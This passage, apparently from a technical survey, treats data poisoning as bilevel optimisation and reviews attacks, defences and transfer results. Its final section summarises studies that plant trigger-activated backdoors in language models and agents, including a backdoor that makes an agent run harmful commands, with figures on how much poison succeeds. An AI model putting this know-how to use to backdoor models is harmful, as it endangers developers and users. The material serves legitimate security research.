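### Using only first derivatives

The value-function reformulation introduced earlier requires that the learner's objective be no higher than $V(D)$, its lowest possible value. One can turn this constraint into a penalty. If $f$ is the attacker's cost, the penalised problem is

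$$\min_{D,\,w}\; f(D, w) + \gamma\,\big[O_L(D,w) - V(D)\big] .$$

The bracket is the amount by which $w$ falls short of being optimal for the learner, and a large $\gamma$ makes any shortfall expensive. To find the gradient, the attacker trains two models on the same data. The first, $\hat w$, minimises the ordinary training objective. The second, $w_\gamma$, minimises $f + \gamma O_L$ and so leans slightly towards the attacker's goal. The gradient with respect to the data is then

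$$\nabla_D f(D, w_\gamma) + \gamma\,\big[\nabla_D O_L(D, w_\gamma) - \nabla_D O_L(D, \hat w)\big],$$

which contains no second derivatives. *A First-order Generative Bilevel Optimization Framework for Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out this formula and cites a lemma that the error shrinks as $\gamma$ grows.

In the two-point example at $z = 0.2$, the true hypergradient of the clean loss is 0.159. The penalty method gives 0.175 with $\gamma = 10$ and 0.161 with $\gamma = 100$. But with $\gamma = 100$, the two derivatives in the bracket differ by only 0.0016, and the method multiplies that difference by 100. If training leaves an error of 0.0016 in either derivative, the estimate shifts by 0.16, about the size of the hypergradient itself. A large $\gamma$ therefore needs very precise training, which the method was supposed to avoid.

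The lemma also requires $\gamma$ to exceed a ratio with the curvature of the training objective in its denominator. Where the loss is flat, as in the one-unit network, no finite $\gamma$ is large enough. The guarantee can be stronger for regression. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* proves that an *exact penalty* exists for its attack on the responses in a regression dataset, meaning that a finite penalty weight is enough.

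Liao and colleagues compared their attack with BOME, a value-function method that uses only first derivatives. Two of their experiments closely match those of Lu and colleagues. Both groups used handwritten digits and 3 poisoning points per 100 clean ones, and their figures for clean accuracy and for TGDA agree to within 0.02 percentage points. It is therefore reasonable to put the results side by side, as drops in accuracy in percentage points:

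| Attack | Logistic regression | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| BOME (first derivatives only) | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| TGDA | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| TGDA with KFAC | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Gradient Canceling, pixels within the clean range | 11.3 | 3.3 |
| Gradient Canceling, pixels unrestricted | 23.0 | 6.1 |

For logistic regression, the attack that fixes a target first does at least twice as much damage as the best hypergradient attack. Even when the learner is convex, an attack with better hypergradients can evidently still end far below the optimum. For the network, the ranking of the attacks depends on whether the pixels must stay in range.

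The result was similar on a related task, in which the attacker slightly alters every training image so that networks trained on them fail on ordinary images. KFAC lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.9% to 23.0% in 3.8 hours, and BOME lowered it to 26.3% in 2.2 hours. A heuristic that doesn't treat the task as a bilevel problem lowered it to 21.8% in under half an hour.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, combine a target model with first-order methods. They attack a *world model*, a network that predicts how a robot's surroundings will respond to its actions. A planner uses those predictions to choose what the robot does. The problem has three levels, because the data determine the world model, which determines the plan. They first use a method based on BOME to find a harmful world model, then look for data that lead to it.

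In the second stage they don't try to make the gradient zero at the target. The developer is fine-tuning an existing model, so the attacker may know the starting weights $w_0$. Let $G$ be the training gradient at $w_0$ on the poisoned data, and $G^*$ the gradient at $w_0$ of the squared difference between the model's predictions and the target's. Hu and colleagues choose data that maximise the cosine of the angle between them,

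$$\frac{G^\top G^*}{\|G\|_2\,\|G^*\|_2} .$$

If the cosine is positive, a sufficiently small training step along $-G$ brings the model's predictions closer to the target's. This guarantee covers only one step from known weights, but fine-tuning takes many steps.

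## How well does the model describe real poisoning?

The bilevel model assumes that the attacker knows the clean data and the learner, that the learner's settings stay fixed, and that the attacker optimises the poisoning points. Real attackers and developers can depart from each of these assumptions. The model is also hard to apply to language models, because nobody can yet solve the bilevel problem for them.

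### Attackers with substitute data or a substitute model

An attacker who doesn't have the training data can collect similar data, and one who doesn't know the learner can guess it. Muñoz-González and colleagues call these substitutes *surrogate data* and *surrogate learners*. The attacker solves the bilevel problem using the substitutes and hopes that the poisoning points also work on the real system.

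An attacker who guesses the victim's settings wrongly may still do almost as much damage. In the ridge regression example with clean points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, if $\alpha = 1$, the best poisoning point with $y = -3$ has $x \approx 4.63$ and gives a clean loss of 8.77. An attacker who wrongly believes that $\alpha = 10$ will choose $x \approx 5.88$, which still gives a clean loss of 8.60 because the damage changes slowly near its maximum. An attacker who needs the model to learn one exact set of weights does not have this margin for error.

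In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) tested substitutes on images of handwritten digits and faces. In the digit experiments, the attacker added up to 125 poisoning points to 500 training images. The substitutes were linear SVMs, SVMs with curved boundaries, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each with weak and strong regularisation. The targets also included random forests (which combine many decision trees) and neural networks.

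The attacks often transferred, usually best when the surrogate was about as strongly regularised as the target. Random forests resisted them fairly well, as did neural networks when the surrogate was a strongly regularised linear model. Demontis and colleagues suggest that such flexible targets can fit a few odd examples without changing their other predictions.

They also derive a measure of how well an attack should transfer. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's validation loss with respect to a poisoning point, and $\hat g$ the same gradient for the surrogate. If the attacker moves the point a small distance along $\hat g$, the target's loss rises by a fraction

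$$\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2\,\|g\|_2}$$

of what the attacker could have achieved by following $g$. This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so an angle of 60 degrees halves the effect. In the experiments, the cosine correlated with how well the attacks transferred.

In some cases, an attack computed on a surrogate model raised the target's test error more than an attack computed on the target itself. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to local optima, since gradient ascent on a smoother surrogate can reach a better optimum. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the attacks maximised validation loss and not test error.

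The choice of surrogate also matters for neural networks. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that poisoning points computed on logistic regression or a simple network did much less damage to other models. Points computed on a convolutional network worked on all the models tested.

These attackers still know which features the learner uses. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, attacks can transfer even when the attacker knows little about the features, but they are less effective.

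### Learners who re-tune their settings

In the bilevel model, the learner responds to poisoning only by choosing weights. Developers also choose the strength of the penalty, often by checking which value works best on validation data, and poisoning can change that choice. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, therefore add the penalty to the upper level:

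$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\text{val}}(\hat w), \quad \max_{D_p}\; F(\hat w) \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \hat w \in \arg\min_{w}\; O_L(D_c \cup D_p,\, \alpha,\, w).$$

The developer picks $\alpha$ to minimise the loss on a small set of trusted validation data, and the attacker picks the poisoning points $D_p$ to maximise the gain $F$. Both depend on the weights that training produces from the clean data $D_c$ and the poisoning points. This is a *multiobjective* bilevel problem because its upper level has two objectives. If the attacker wants general damage and knows the validation data, the objectives are exact opposites and the upper level becomes

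$$\min_{\alpha}\, \max_{D_p}\; L_{\text{val}}(\hat w).$$

As written, this formula lets the attacker choose poisoning points in response to $\alpha$, whereas a real developer tunes $\alpha$ after the points are in place. Knowing $\alpha$ can only help the attacker, so an exact solution would not underestimate the damage.

In the ridge regression example, a fixed penalty can lead to a wrong estimate of the damage. Suppose the developer has trusted data on the line $y = x$, and the attacker may place one point with the answer $-3$ anywhere between $x = 0$ and $x = 10$.

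| Penalty | Clean loss without an attack | Clean loss under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$, fixed | 0.14 | 8.8 |
| $\alpha = 100$, fixed | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Re-tuned on trusted data | 0 | 5.0 |

If the poisoning point reverses the trend, the developer can raise $\alpha$ until the slope is almost zero, which limits the clean loss to about 5. An analyst who assumed $\alpha$ stayed at 1 would overestimate the damage to this developer.

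The two fixed penalties again show a trade-off between robustness and a good fit, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also found in experiments. Their three tasks were to distinguish the digits 0 and 8, trousers and pullovers, and photographs of aeroplanes and frogs. In each task, the attacker replaced up to 1,750 (35%) of the 5,000 training images. The developer had 500 trusted validation images, or 1,000 for the photographs. All results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

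The test error of logistic regression rose steeply with the number of poisoning points, both without a penalty and with a penalty that the developer had tuned on clean data and then kept fixed. A very strong fixed penalty limited the rise but made the model less accurate when there was no attack, especially on the photographs. When the penalty was re-tuned on the trusted images, the error was about as low as with no penalty when there was no attack, and close to the error with the very strong penalty under heavy poisoning. The re-tuned penalty grew with the number of poisoning points and then levelled off. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), an earlier paper by the same team, reported similar results for penalties on the squared weights, and the new experiments extend them to penalties on absolute values.

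Regularisation helped even more in neural networks with two hidden layers. When each layer had its own penalty, the penalties on the later layers generally rose faster, which suggests that the attack affected those layers most.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that earlier work with fixed penalties was too pessimistic. But their attack may be too weak, because it uses gradient steps and optimises the poisoning points in batches of 350 without revising earlier batches.

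The defence also depends on trusted data, because with ordinary cross-validation the developer would tune the penalty on data that include poisoning points. More trusted data didn't always help, because the attacker in these experiments also knew the validation images. With re-tuning, a smaller validation set led to a lower test error on the digits and clothes but a higher one on the photographs.

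Costa and colleagues' simple upper bound on the clean loss, $(n+q)\log 2$, holds for any penalty strength $\alpha$, so it still applies if the developer re-tunes $\alpha$. Their tighter bounds, computed with SCIP, apply only to $\alpha = 1$.

### Attacks without optimisation

Some attackers may not need to solve the bilevel problem. The heuristic in *The Hammer and the Nut* looks for the region where examples of one class are densest and places poisoning points there with the label of the other class. The two classes then overlap so that no linear boundary can separate them. The heuristic doesn't use the training set or retrain the model. Each poisoning point is a weighted combination of a few real examples, so the heuristic chooses only 15 numbers for a digit image instead of 784, and 30 for a colour photograph instead of 3,072.

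The experiments compared this heuristic with gradient attacks on the bilevel problem, for linear SVMs and logistic regression. There were two pairs of digits and two pairs of photograph classes, with weak and strong regularisation and five runs for each combination. The heuristic matched the gradient attacks, did better in some cases with weak regularisation, and was much faster. The table gives the range of average times needed to generate poisoning points equal to 20% of the final training set:

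| Learner and data | Gradient attack | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, digits | 123–168 s | 11 s |
| Logistic regression, digits | 261–460 s | 11 s |
| SVM, photographs | 40–116 s | 6–7 s |
| Logistic regression, photographs | 6,386–17,789 s | 7–9 s |

In a two-dimensional example, the heuristic chose a region far from where the bilevel problem's loss was highest. An attack can evidently do a lot of damage without being close to an optimal one.

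This is a strong argument against bilevel optimisation for someone who only wants to damage a linear classifier. It is much weaker for a defender who wants to know the worst case, because the heuristic, like the gradient attacks, gives only a lower bound on the possible damage. The heuristic also applies only to general damage, because its objective has no target model or target prediction.

### Language models

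In *pretraining*, developers train a large language model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. They then train it further on smaller, selected datasets. In recent experiments on poisoning these models, researchers mostly insert poisoned text and measure the result, without solving a bilevel problem.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning experiments, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even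 when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

This only seems to contradict the bilevel model, in which clean data dilute the poison, because a trigger hardly ever occurs in clean data. In the ridge regression example, which has no trigger, dilution would have a large effect. If there were 100 copies of each clean point, a single poisoning point could lower the slope only to 0.78, compared with $-0.32$ before.

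Suppose the regression has a second feature that equals 1 when a trigger is present and 0 in all the clean data, and that there is enough clean data to keep the first weight at 1. The attacker adds $q$ points with $x = 1$, the trigger and the answer $-3$. With $\alpha = 1$, training gives the trigger a weight of $-4q/(q+1)$, which doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. Nine points are enough to change the prediction at $x = 1$ from 1 to $-2.6$ when the trigger is present. The leader-follower model is therefore compatible with attacks that need a near-constant number of poisoning points, although language models may learn triggers differently.

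Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and didn't check whether the backdoors survive the later stages of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which at most 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The attacker knew nothing about the model's design or the training recipe, and aimed to make the agent issue a harmful command when a trigger appeared.

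With 0.1% poisoning and 32 attempts per prompt, the attack succeeded at least once on 92.7% of test prompts for a model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion, and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. A different type of trigger was much less effective, succeeding on 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. Tests of the agents' ordinary abilities did not reveal the backdoor.

All three models trained on the same amount of text, so these results can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters. The attack still worked occasionally on the largest model when the poisoned share was 0.0005%. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used.

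In both studies the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker who posts text on the web also needs the developer's crawlers to collect it and the filters to keep it, which the bilevel model omits. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) presents a method for measuring how much injected content survives crawling and filtering. Earlier research concentrated on a few sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern pretraining dataset.

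#### General damage

When poisoning uses no trigger, the damage depends on the share of the text that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^a$, with a non-integer exponent $a$ that varied with model size and training length.

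If the learner is smooth and strongly convex, however, a small share $\varepsilon$ of a fixed type of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. This follows from the implicit function theorem, which also gives the hypergradient. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so the damage is normally proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, and halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter.

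Halder and colleagues obtain other exponents from a modified ridge regression in which the clean data contain rare, very large values and the learner caps each example's influence at a level that depends on the amount of poison. A higher cap preserves more information from the rare clean examples but gives the poison more influence. If the probability of a value above $t$ falls as $t^{-3}$, the best cap gives an exponent of 0.6 when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, and 1.33 when examples are plentiful. The link to language models is still a hypothesis.

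#### Choosing the poisoned examples

Attacks on language models can work without optimisation, but the choice of poisoned examples still matters. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to install three backdoors. They kept the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed. When they varied only which examples they poisoned, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. A defender who tests only a few random sets of poisoned examples could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

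There are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose 9 examples out of 900, and testing each one requires a complete fine-tuning run. Muhamed and colleagues train a second model to predict which combinations will work, test the most promising ones and use the results to improve the predictions. With 1,500 runs, their method averaged a 77% success rate on their smaller benchmark. The best of 1,500 random sets averaged 56%, and so did the strongest method that scores each example separately, with the same number of runs. One of those scoring methods uses the same curvature correction as the hypergradient formula and averaged 30%, though with only ten runs.

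Scoring poisoned examples separately does not account for how they interact. For one backdoor, using the four examples that worked best individually gave a success rate of 49%. Choosing four examples one after another to complement each other gave 76%, and using four copies of the best single example gave 0%.

The selected sets transferred only partly to nine other models. For two of the backdoors they beat random sets on six of the nine models, and for the third they did so on four. Batch size also mattered when Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data. The selected sets failed completely if every training step used the whole dataset, but with small batches some runs still had success rates of up to 71%.
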